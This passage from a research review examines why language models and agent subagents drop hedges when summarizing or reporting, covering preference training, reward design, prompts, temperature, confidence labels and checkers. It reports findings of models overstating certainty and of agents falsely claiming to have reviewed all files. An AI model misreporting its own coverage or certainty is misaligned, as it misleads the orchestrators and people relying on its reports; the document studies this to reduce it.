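Even when a model is given exact figures for how uncertain a claim is, it may choose the wrong words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on 100 simulated estimates of a probability, such as the chance of a flood. The models described the likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "virtually certain" to "exceptionally unlikely", and the uncertainty of the estimate with one of seven others. They usually chose the same phrase when asked again, but their choices followed the numbers poorly, especially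 for uncertainty.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then supplied the relevant statistics, so the models no longer had to work them out. The models' choices depended less on whether the topic was cancer or restaurants, but still didn't follow the numbers well. The researchers infer that the difficulty lies in putting the numbers into words.

However, the test for uncertainty was somewhat unfair. Its score penalized models for leaving some phrases unused, even though the vaguest estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, which is too small to call "completely uncertain". Most of the models were also small. The result suggests that models may express their own uncertainty badly, as a subagent might when it writes its first report, but copying an existing "may" doesn't require a model to put its own uncertainty into words.

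### Prior belief in the claim

A model might strengthen claims it already believes and weaken claims it doubts. If so, a subagent that has often read about retry storms would be quick to blame retries. Belem and colleagues asked models for their views on each scientific finding and combined the answers into a score for how strongly the model supported or opposed it. They then compared this score with the change in certainty when the model rewrote the finding.

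There was no meaningful relationship between the models' stated beliefs and the changes. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was about −0.1, but it should have been clearly positive if belief drove the changes. Stated beliefs are an imperfect measure of what models believe, but the result does not support this explanation.

A model may also drop hedges because it was trained on many confident sentences about a topic and reproduces their wording, regardless of its stated confidence in the claim. Belem and colleagues suggest this is one reason models changed scientific findings more than sentences from X-ray reports, which describe a patient who isn't in the training data. Even among the least certain X-ray sentences, models raised the certainty of only 25% to 30%, well below the share for scientific findings.

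But the prompts also differed. The one for paraphrasing scientific findings included the instruction to "avoid copying phrases from the provided text", and the one for X-ray sentences did not. A model that follows this instruction has to replace phrases like "these results suggest", and few replacements are exactly as cautious. This could explain part of why 50.6% of the scientific findings shifted on average when paraphrased, compared with 29.7% of the X-ray sentences.

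Log files are more like X-ray reports, because a subagent has never read about these particular files. But it has probably read many confident explanations of why web services slow down, and the familiar wording of these explanations could still affect its conclusion.

### Writing conventions

Models may also have learned that some kinds of text sound confident. News stories are supposed to tell readers what scientists found, while academic papers are expected to hedge. If so, a model should make a finding sound more certain when it rewrites it as news than when it paraphrases it.

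It does. These are the averages for the five models in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, in percent of rewrites:

| Task | More certain | Less certain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of a scientific finding | 26.7 | 23.9 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite as news | 39.7 | 24.6 | 15.1 |

Paraphrasing changed the certainty of about half of the findings, raising and lowering it almost equally often. Most of the net increase for scientific sentences therefore comes from the news task. This is clearest for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose published averages imply that it raised certainty in about 24% of its paraphrases and lowered it in about as many, but that in the news task it raised certainty twice as often as it lowered it.

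The models changed the certainty of these findings much more often than the journalists had, so they weren't simply reproducing what journalists do. They may have learned an exaggerated version of journalism in which every story opens by announcing a discovery.

Writing for a general audience doesn't always put hedges at greater risk. Four of the five models changed the certainty of X-ray sentences less often when simplifying them for patients than when paraphrasing them. Only the simplifying prompt told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. A prompt's instructions can apparently matter more than the conventions of the genre.

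The conventions of agent reports may lead models to drop hedges, but no one seems to have tested this. Incident reports have a "root cause" section and research summaries have a "key findings" section, and both headings suggest that the matter is settled. The Fulton Hogan report became firmest under such a heading, though the heading may not have been the cause.

### Preference training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on preferences. People or other models compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these choices and then scores the language model's responses during training. If *r* is the score, the predicted chance that a rater picks response *A* over response *B* is usually

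$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If raters dislike hedges even slightly, the language model may learn to avoid them.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from different stages of training. When answering questions, the versions without RLHF used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, and the versions with RLHF did the opposite.

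Zhou and colleagues then used a reward model to score short answers to questions about capital cities. The average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements that expressed certainty, and −1.86 for statements that expressed uncertainty. By the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain statements corresponds to a predicted probability of more than 99% that a rater would pick the plain one.

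The preference data behind this reward model showed a much weaker bias. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters seem to have preferred statements with neither. Some of the raters' bias against hedges may be justified, because a writer who hedges is more likely to be wrong. The reward model's penalty applied to wording alone, so it is harder to justify.

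Newer reward models still penalize hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, one of which was the model that Zhou and colleagues had used. Most of the others were close to the state of the art. Each answer came in a direct version ("The answer is...") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). A good reward model should rank the four combinations like this, where *C* is a correct answer, *I* an incorrect one, and *U* an expression of uncertainty:

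$$r(C) \geq r(C+U) \geq r(I+U) \geq r(I)$$

All five models broke the last part of this rule by scoring wrong answers higher when those answers were direct. Their accuracy at choosing right answers over wrong ones also fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer had the hedge. Three of the five models share a training method, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias by subtracting one direction from a reward model's internal activations. The corrected models scored direct answers higher when they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher when they had not. So the reward models contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but their bias against hedging outweighed it.

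However, preference training doesn't always discourage hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts the hedges in a small image-description model's answers before and after it was trained on a judge model's preferences. Across three benchmarks, hedges rose from 1,874 to 4,263, and phrases such as "appears to be" roughly doubled. The counts aren't adjusted for answer length.

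A reward model can also learn to favor hedges. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), one reward model learned from pairs in which the preferred answer was politer and contained 37% more hedges. Afterwards, the correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging between two answers rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers were also 29% longer, so politeness or length may account for some of the increase.

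The instructions to raters also vary. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) quotes the definition of honesty in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, under which models should "express uncertainty towards the given problem". Such a definition doesn't guarantee careful models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) finds confident hallucinations in 7.3% of answers after training on UltraFeedback and 7.7% after training on an older Anthropic dataset, though it measures confidence by the model's probabilities rather than its wording.

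Preference training can therefore push hedging up or down, depending on what the raters reward. The studies don't show that it causes the loss of hedges in summaries. As Belem and colleagues point out, the earlier work on preference training concerns answering questions, not rewriting. A rater might dislike "I'm not sure" in an answer about a capital city but accept "the trial suggests" in a summary of a trial. A subagent's report contains both kinds of doubt, because it describes what the sources say and what the subagent failed to check. Phrases about one's own knowledge, such as "I'm not sure", are closer to the second kind, so the penalty that Fein and colleagues measured may matter most for the subagent's own doubts.

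### Rewards for the final answer

Some developers also train orchestrators to delegate. The clearest public description is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model by the Chinese lab Moonshot. During this training, the orchestrator's reward is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards starting subagents, the second rewards subtasks they complete, and the third rewards the success and quality of the final result. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ shrink to zero over training, so eventually only the third term remains. No term specifically rewards a report that keeps its hedges.

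Moonshot freezes the subagents at this stage, so training doesn't change them, and treats their reports as observations, like the output of any other tool. It does this partly because a correct final answer doesn't prove that every subagent did good work. If a subagent in this system overstates its findings, the cause must be its earlier training or the orchestrator's brief.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Its orchestrator earns rewards for a correct answer, the right output format, varied tool use and efficiency. Only the text the orchestrator writes affects its training. For questions with a known answer, the main reward is 1 if the final answer matches it and 0 if it doesn't.

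Neither work measured hedging, but a simple calculation shows the effect of such a reward. The subagent in the earlier example gave retries a 36% chance of being the cause, ahead of two alternatives. If the orchestrator answers "retries", its expected reward is 0.36. The expected reward is the same if it answers "probably retries, but untested", as long as the scoring program extracts the same answer. If it answers "unresolved", it gets 0.

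The reward is therefore the same with or without the hedge, but it is higher for a guess than for an admission that the question is open. Because a hedge adds words, any extra reward for brevity would favor leaving it out. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* includes length in its efficiency reward, though the effect on hedges is unknown.

The same reward does encourage the orchestrator to pay attention to hedges in the reports it reads. If one subagent is sure and another is guessing, trusting the first will more often lead to the right answer. Training could therefore produce an orchestrator that weighs its subagents' doubts well but leaves them out of its own conclusion. This is also an inference, and the effect could be different if the reward comes from a judge that grades the quality of written answers and favors cautious ones.

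Agents are rarely trained with rewards for individual messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) covers 84 works on training agent teams and related topics. Only two attach a training signal to individual messages, and only one of those estimates how a message affected the outcome. Zhang also warns that agents may pad their messages when a judge scores them, so a crude reward for hedging could fill reports with empty qualifications.

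Other training methods could affect subagents' reports more directly. *WideSeek-R1* trains a lead agent and its subagents together with reinforcement learning, which could change how the subagents write. Lan and colleagues instead trained their SearchSwarm model to imitate runs that followed their detailed instructions. Such a model can learn either to state remaining uncertainty or to overstate findings, depending on what the reports in those runs do.

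Zhang found no public information on whether reinforcement learning targets delegation in Codex or Claude Code, two of the most widely used systems.

### Which causes could apply to subagent reports

The most direct evidence suggests that models drop hedges because they are shortening text or following writing conventions. Both factors predicted when certainty would rise in rewritten text, though neither explains all of the increase. There is evidence against the idea that models strengthen claims they believe, and against the idea that they can't recognize hedges, although they may still overlook one in a long document.

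Preference training is a credible cause of dropped hedges, because reward models penalize expressions of uncertainty. But none of these studies compared how the same model rewrites a hedged text before and after preference training. The effect of final-answer rewards on hedges also remains untested.

All the direct tests used texts written by someone else. A subagent reports on its own investigation, so it also has to decide which uncertainties to mention. A model that copies every "may" could still omit that it opened only 3 of 40 files.

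## What keeps uncertainty in the reports, and at what cost?

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Three of the studies already described tested such instructions, which ranged from harmful to fairly useful, apparently depending on what they asked for.

### Asking for accuracy, certainty or hedges

In their study of research summaries, Peters and Chin-Yee told some models "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". This instruction multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26) compared with a plain request for a summary. The table shows the percentage of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that contained a broad conclusion, for the six models that received all three prompts. Broad conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts themselves.

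| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Only Claude improved when asked for accuracy. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall, but it helped LLaMA and hurt DeepSeek considerably.

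Peters and Chin-Yee compare the prompt's backfiring to "ironic rebound", in which people who try not to think of something think of it more, though they warn against reading human psychology into models. The prompt also never mentioned scope, which may matter because a model can change "did not increase" to "does not increase" without classifying the change as inaccurate. That would explain why the prompt failed to help, but not why it did harm.

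They also suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense, though they didn't test this. The instruction would almost certainly improve the scores, which depend largely on tense, but it wouldn't stop a summary from leaving out doses or time limits.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* tested the effect of adding three instructions, one at a time, to prompts for rewriting scientific findings: keep the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and don't change the certainty. With all three, the share of findings whose certainty shifted fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. The first two instructions reduced upward and downward shifts in proportion, so shifts toward more certainty were still more common. The certainty instruction removed most of that imbalance. In paraphrases with all three instructions, 19.4% of findings shifted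 upward and 20.7% downward.

Overstatements and understatements that cancel out on average can still mislead an orchestrator, because it acts on individual claims. If one subagent overstates a weak finding and another understates a strong one, the average certainty is right, but the orchestrator still trusts the weak finding over the strong one.

However, the 40% figure may overstate how badly the instruction failed. The judge model may have flagged some shifts by mistake, and Belem and colleagues kept the paraphrasing prompt's request to avoid copying phrases from the text when they added the new instructions.

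Du and colleagues tested a more specific "guarded" prompt, which told models to use only information from the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep hedged statements hedged. Among the source diagnoses that remained in the output, the share that kept their original level of certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points. The gains were larger in handoff summaries than in patient versions, but even the best result was only 62.5%.

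That percentage ignores diagnoses that the summary left out. Per 100 items in the source, the handoff summaries changed as follows, with the plain prompt before each arrow and the guarded prompt after it:

| Model | Gone | Level kept | Now definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 → 32 | 24 → 42 | 23 → 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 → 38 | 23 → 39 | 19 → 15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47 → 41 | 24 → 33 | 20 → 17 |

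The biggest change is that more items survived with their certainty intact, but some of these may be statements of absence rather than hedges. The drop in items that became definite is better evidence that the prompt protected real hedges. That drop was modest, at about 3 to 6 items per 100. In Claude Haiku's patient versions, the number of such items didn't drop, staying at about 15 per 100.

The three studies used different models, texts and measures, so their results can't be used to rank prompts, but the instructions about certainty or hedges helped, and the one about accuracy alone did harm. A brief to a subagent should probably include "state how many files you read, and keep 'may' where your notes say 'may'" rather than "be accurate". Even this isn't reliable, since the subagent that "confirmed" Fulton Hogan's role had instructions to report its uncertainty honestly.

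A result from Jiao and colleagues suggests that such instructions can help a model pass on a caveat stated in its sources, but not work out one that the sources leave unstated. Their standard prompt asked models to state how well established an answer was and to be accurate about the strength of the evidence. GPT-4o-mini presented 96 of 100 weakly sourced claims as established with both requests in the prompt, and 95 without them. When one of the pages carried an editor's note that the claim was unverified, GPT-4o-mini ignored the note in 4 of 100 cases with the requests and in 28 without them.

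### Does a lower temperature help?

The evidence conflicts on whether a low temperature helps. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for important summaries, because the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of 0, increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20% compared with sampling at a temperature of 1. Most of the additional shifts were toward greater certainty.

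The two findings can both be true, because a summary can stay in the past tense, and so avoid a broad conclusion, while dropping the word "may". The studies also differ in their tasks, models and the temperatures they compare, and the advice to use temperature 0 is based on only 400 of the 4,300 summaries of abstracts.

The way temperature works suggests another explanation. A model gives every possible next word a score, *z*, and the temperature, *T*, determines how strongly it favors the words with high scores:

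$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 would choose "causes" 60% of the time and "may cause" 40% of the time, with each counted as a single word for simplicity. At 0.5 it would choose "causes" 69% of the time, and at 0 it would choose "causes" every time. If the model had instead preferred "may cause", a lower temperature would have made it choose the hedge more often.

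A low temperature therefore makes a model's wording more typical of that model, but not necessarily more careful. Most of the models in *From 'May' to 'Is'* tended to raise certainty, so greedy decoding may strengthen that tendency. The older models in the summarizing study may have tended to use the past tense for medical results. Neither study tested this explanation.

Other results give little reason to rely on temperature. When Jiao and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.7, the share of weak claims presented as established fell from 96% to 90% for GPT-4o-mini but rose from 74% to 78% for GPT-4.1-mini. Du and colleagues ran all their models at 0, and many hedged diagnoses still became definite. A developer who wants to use temperature would have to test it on their own model and kind of report.

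### Attaching a label to the claim

A report can use a separate field to state how well supported a claim is, so the warning doesn't depend on the wording of the prose. Jiao and colleagues tested this with their 100 fictional claims that all trace back to one weak source. A model read the five web pages and wrote a short briefing. The model that answered the user received the briefing but not the pages, much like an orchestrator reading a subagent's report.

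In the basic version, the prompt asked only for a short summary of the findings. In the second, the model also had to record where the claim came from, choosing between independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting, or unknown. The same model wrote the briefing and the answer in both versions. In the third, Claude Opus wrote the briefing and the record, and the other models only answered. All figures are out of 100 weak claims, and the last three columns show how many the answering model called established.

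| Answering model | Recognized as weak | Own briefing | Own briefing and label | Opus's briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o correctly identified 97 of the claims as weak when the record included a question about their sources. But when it had only its own prose briefing, it called 76 of the claims established. Adding its own label to the briefing cut this to 3, all of which it had mislabeled. The label helped much less with GPT-4o-mini, which had recognized only 23 weak claims.

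Part of the improvement may come just from asking about sources, which the basic prompt didn't mention. To test this, Jiao and colleagues told Opus to explain in a prose briefing how the claim was grounded, with no separate record. In 400 answers, the four answering models never called a weak claim established. So explicit instructions can be enough to get a warning across in prose, at least when a strong model writes it. The researchers didn't test whether GPT-4o would write equally clear briefings with the same instructions.

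The results were identical when a program wrote Opus's record into the label as a fixed English sentence instead of JSON. The label seems to preserve uncertainty because no model rewords the verdict before it reaches the reader.

### When the label is wrong

The answering models almost always followed the labels. When Opus did the labeling, they called no weak claim established, even when their own confident briefing contradicted the label. Following the labels is useful only if the labels are right. When GPT-4.1-mini did the labeling, it wrongly marked 41 of the 100 weak claims as independently supported. The four answering models presented these claims as established in 159 of 164 cases, but did so in none of the 236 cases where a weak claim was labeled correctly.

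Labels don't always have this much influence. In Kwon's access-control test, GPT-4o-mini ignored the label "unverified". Here, the prompt told the model to take the record into account, and the record included a reason for its verdict, which may explain the difference.

A developer therefore has to test the labeler on both weak and well-supported claims. Mistral-7B correctly labeled all 100 weak claims but only 1 of 96 well-supported ones, because it labeled nearly everything weak. Nine models, including cheap ones such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made no mistakes on either set.

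Each handoff in this experiment contained a single claim. A real report may contain ten claims with different kinds of support, and an orchestrator that merges several reports could drop a label or attach it to the wrong claim. Jiao and colleagues didn't test this. Their labels also had no option for a claim that many pages repeat from one reliable source, so they added a count of independent sources to the version they released.

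For the slow web service, the record might read "Files read: 3 of 40. Pattern found in: 2 of 3. Cause tested: no." Required fields would force the subagent to address what its report left out, but it could still falsely claim full coverage, as many agents did in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues. Software could fill in the number of files from the subagent's tool calls, but it would have more difficulty determining whether the subagent had tested the cause.

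### Why a probability can't replace the evidence

Even when each subagent attaches an accurate probability to its conclusion, the reports can leave out information the orchestrator needs. Chu and Shen (2026) give an example in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. One agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, another knows which type was delivered, and the orchestrator must determine whether they match. There are two types, both equally likely, so each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever type it sees. The two reports together still leave the chance at 50%, but the orchestrator would know the answer if the agents named the connectors.

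The cost can be written as a difference between two log losses:

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U)$$

Here *R*\* is the lowest expected loss achievable with the information in parentheses. *P*\* stands for the agents' exact probabilities and *U* for the evidence behind them. In the connector example, the lowest expected loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when only the probabilities are available, and 0 when the evidence is. Better calibration can't reduce the 0.69 nats, because the probabilities are already exact.

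In a more complicated version, agents compared an order with a product on several features, such as connector type, capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. A final model that received the specifications themselves answered all 60 correctly. Two of the three models tested had reported exactly correct probabilities, so their errors came from information that was lost when the specifications were reduced to probabilities.

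Probabilities are enough when each agent has independent evidence about the same question. Chu and Shen gave three agents separate sensor readings, each 70% reliable, of one machine. For both Qwen models, a formula that multiplied the evidence together and counted shared information only once recovered the exact combined probability.

Suppose one subagent finds that the retries began at 14:05, and another finds that the database slowed at 14:02. Each might reasonably give retries a 50% chance of being the cause, but the two times together point toward the database. The orchestrator can see this only if the subagents report the times, and they can't know in advance that the times will matter.

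Sending every fact isn't always best, however. In another test, one agent had a table of error codes and a second knew which code mattered. With messages limited to 64 tokens, sending as much of the table as would fit produced 74 correct answers out of 100, while first asking which code mattered produced 100. A more compact encoding let small tables fit in a single message, which removed the advantage of asking.

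A table with 1,024 entries fit into 256 tokens with the same encoding, but Qwen3.5-27B answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly from it, and all 25 when it could reason for longer. A complete report can therefore be hard to use, and a follow-up question may take less computation. But the orchestrator has to identify what to ask about, and the subagent must still have access to its evidence. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, left out the code it was supposed to ask about in 32 of 50 exchanges.

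These were artificial tasks with exact answers. They show that decisive evidence can be lost when a finding is reported as a probability, but not how often this happens in ordinary reports.

### Training agents to report and use confidence

The rewards for correct final answers described earlier give an agent no reason to admit doubt. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* by Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), agents also earn a reward for stating an accurate confidence, *c*. If *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, that reward is

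$$r = 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

provided the output has the right format. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. Take the subagent that gives retries a 36% chance of being the cause. It can expect 0.77 for stating 36%, but only 0.37 for stating 99%.

The agent passes on its confidence with its answer and evidence. Fan and colleagues then trained the receiving agent on real reports from the first agent, including wrong ones. To teach it to act on the confidence number, they gave extra weight to the parts of its output that changed most when they hid that number. All agents started from Qwen3-8B, and the table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

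| Task | One trained agent | Trained team, no confidence passed on | Trained team, confidence passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, one handoff | 50.5 | 47.5 | 59.0 |
| Web questions, two reports merged | 50.5 | 54.8 | 61.5 |
| Review of logic answers | 71.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Review of mathematics answers | 72.8 | 72.9 | 78.7 |

The receiving agent used the confidence number. When the researchers hid it in the one-handoff task, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 50.0%. But an unreliable number can be worse than none. In the mathematics reviews, hiding the number lowered accuracy by about one point, while replacing it with a random one lowered accuracy by more than five. A version trained without the part of the objective that directly calibrates the number answered 51.8% of the merged-report questions correctly, fewer than the team that passed on no confidence at all.

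The method needs access to the model's internal scores for two tokens, because the software reads the confidence from them. When the agents wrote their confidence as text instead, accuracy in the one-handoff task was only 50.0%. Training also needs questions with known answers, which are easy to find for trivia but hard to find for questions like "why is this service slow?" The confidence score covers a whole answer, so a reader can't tell from it which of a report's claims is in doubt.

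Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to express uncertainty in words instead. For each of 5,654 questions, they sampled ten answers and measured how often the other answers agreed with each one, or at least did not contradict it. They then added a matching hedge, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% agreement, "likely" for 55% to 70%, and "certain" for above 90%. Finally, they trained the model to write these hedged answers itself.

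The score measures how closely the confidence expressed in each answer matched the consistency of the model's answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means no relationship. Training raised OLMo2 7B's score from 0.53 to 0.79, while asking it to express uncertainty had raised it only to 0.55. The larger OLMo2 13B scored 0.76 to 0.78 on three sets of questions, including two it hadn't trained on, and lost 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

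The trained answers can be confusing. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the 13B model answered "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". This accurately reflects its low confidence in its best guess, but an orchestrator could easily read it as evidence against Elsley. The hedges also reflect how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they are correct. Nearly all the answers contained a single claim, so the study doesn't show whether the training would work for a long report.

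Neither method teaches a model to keep the hedges in a text it summarizes. Belem and colleagues suggest training on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalizing those that don't. Du and colleagues suggest something similar, but neither group has tested its ideas.

### Checking reports for lost hedges

Common measures of summary quality don't detect lost hedges. Du and colleagues calculated BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, for all their outputs. It was about 82% under every condition, although the share of surviving diagnoses that kept their level of certainty ranged from 34% to 63%. Changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" hardly affects the similarity of two long documents.

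A program that matches hedge words to particular claims takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but a judge model is better at recognizing reworded hedges. Belem and colleagues suggest that such a judge could reject rewrites that change a claim's certainty, or choose the best of several candidates, but they used theirs only to measure these changes.

The judge's alarms would be more useful if claims often became too certain. Suppose it caught 91% of increases in certainty and raised a false alarm for 9% of unchanged claims, as an earlier version did on constructed pairs. If 25 of 100 claims had become too certain, it would catch about 23 and raise about 7 false alarms, so roughly three quarters of its alarms would be right. If only 5 had, it would catch 4 or 5 and raise 8 or 9 false alarms, so only about a third would be right. A false alarm wastes little work if it only leads a model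 to compare the wording again, but much more if it sends a subagent back to repeat its investigation.

The check also needs the right source. In the log file example, software would catch the missing "3 of 40" only by comparing the subagent's report with its notes and tool calls. Keeping those notes and tool calls also lets later agents summarize from the original, which helped in the chains of text games.

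### What longer and more cautious reports cost

Labels needn't be expensive. Jiao and colleagues report that Claude Opus cost $12.80 per 1,000 questions when it read the web pages and answered directly. The total was $11.40 when Opus wrote a briefing and label and a cheap model answered from them, and $1.50 when GPT-5 mini was the labeler. But GPT-5 mini also avoided calling any weak claim established when it answered from the pages itself, so the handoff may not be the cheapest option.

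The greater drawback may be that well-supported findings start to sound doubtful. The answering models confirmed all 384 well-supported claims when they had the fixed record, but only 344 when Opus explained the grounding in prose. Opus sometimes added caveats unrelated to whether the sources were independent, and the answering models took these as reasons for doubt.

Prompts can have the same effect. With the standard prompt, which asked about the strength of the evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 76 of 96 well-supported claims. When Jiao and colleagues removed that request, it accepted 94 and still called none of the weak claims established, so for this model the request only added caution.

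It is unclear how often instructions to preserve uncertainty make claims too weak. In the medical records, models given the guarded prompt added hedging to no more than 2% of surviving items. However, that benchmark contains no diagnoses that the doctor stated as definitely present, so it can't measure how often models change "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia". *From 'May' to 'Is'* did include confident statements, and about a fifth of its paraphrases were less certain than the source, even with the instruction to preserve certainty.

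Some excess caution may still be worthwhile. Suppose, as before, that testing a claim loses 1 unit and acting on a false one loses 10. Suppose also that half of all weakly supported claims are false, that all well-supported ones are true, and that the orchestrator tests whatever it doesn't consider established. With their own plain briefings, the four answering models called 326 of 400 weak claims established (81.5%). Each weak claim they accepted without a test would lose 5 units on average instead of 1. Opus's careful prose avoided this loss but led to unnecessary tests of 40 of 384 well-supported claims.

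With these numbers, the careful prose is worthwhile if more than about 3 in 100 claims are weak. This estimate assumes that plain briefings never cast doubt on a well-supported claim, and it counts any advantage from having Opus as the writer as an effect of the instructions. If running a test were nearly as bad as making a mistake, the caution could easily do more harm than good.

Caution also does less harm when it is selective. Kwon's instruction to distrust every stored record made agents escalate correct requests too. Fan and colleagues sent only some answers back for another search. Rechecking the 20% with the lowest confidence raised accuracy in the one-handoff task by 0.74 percentage points, while rechecking a random 20% lowered it by 0.17 points, because another search can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.
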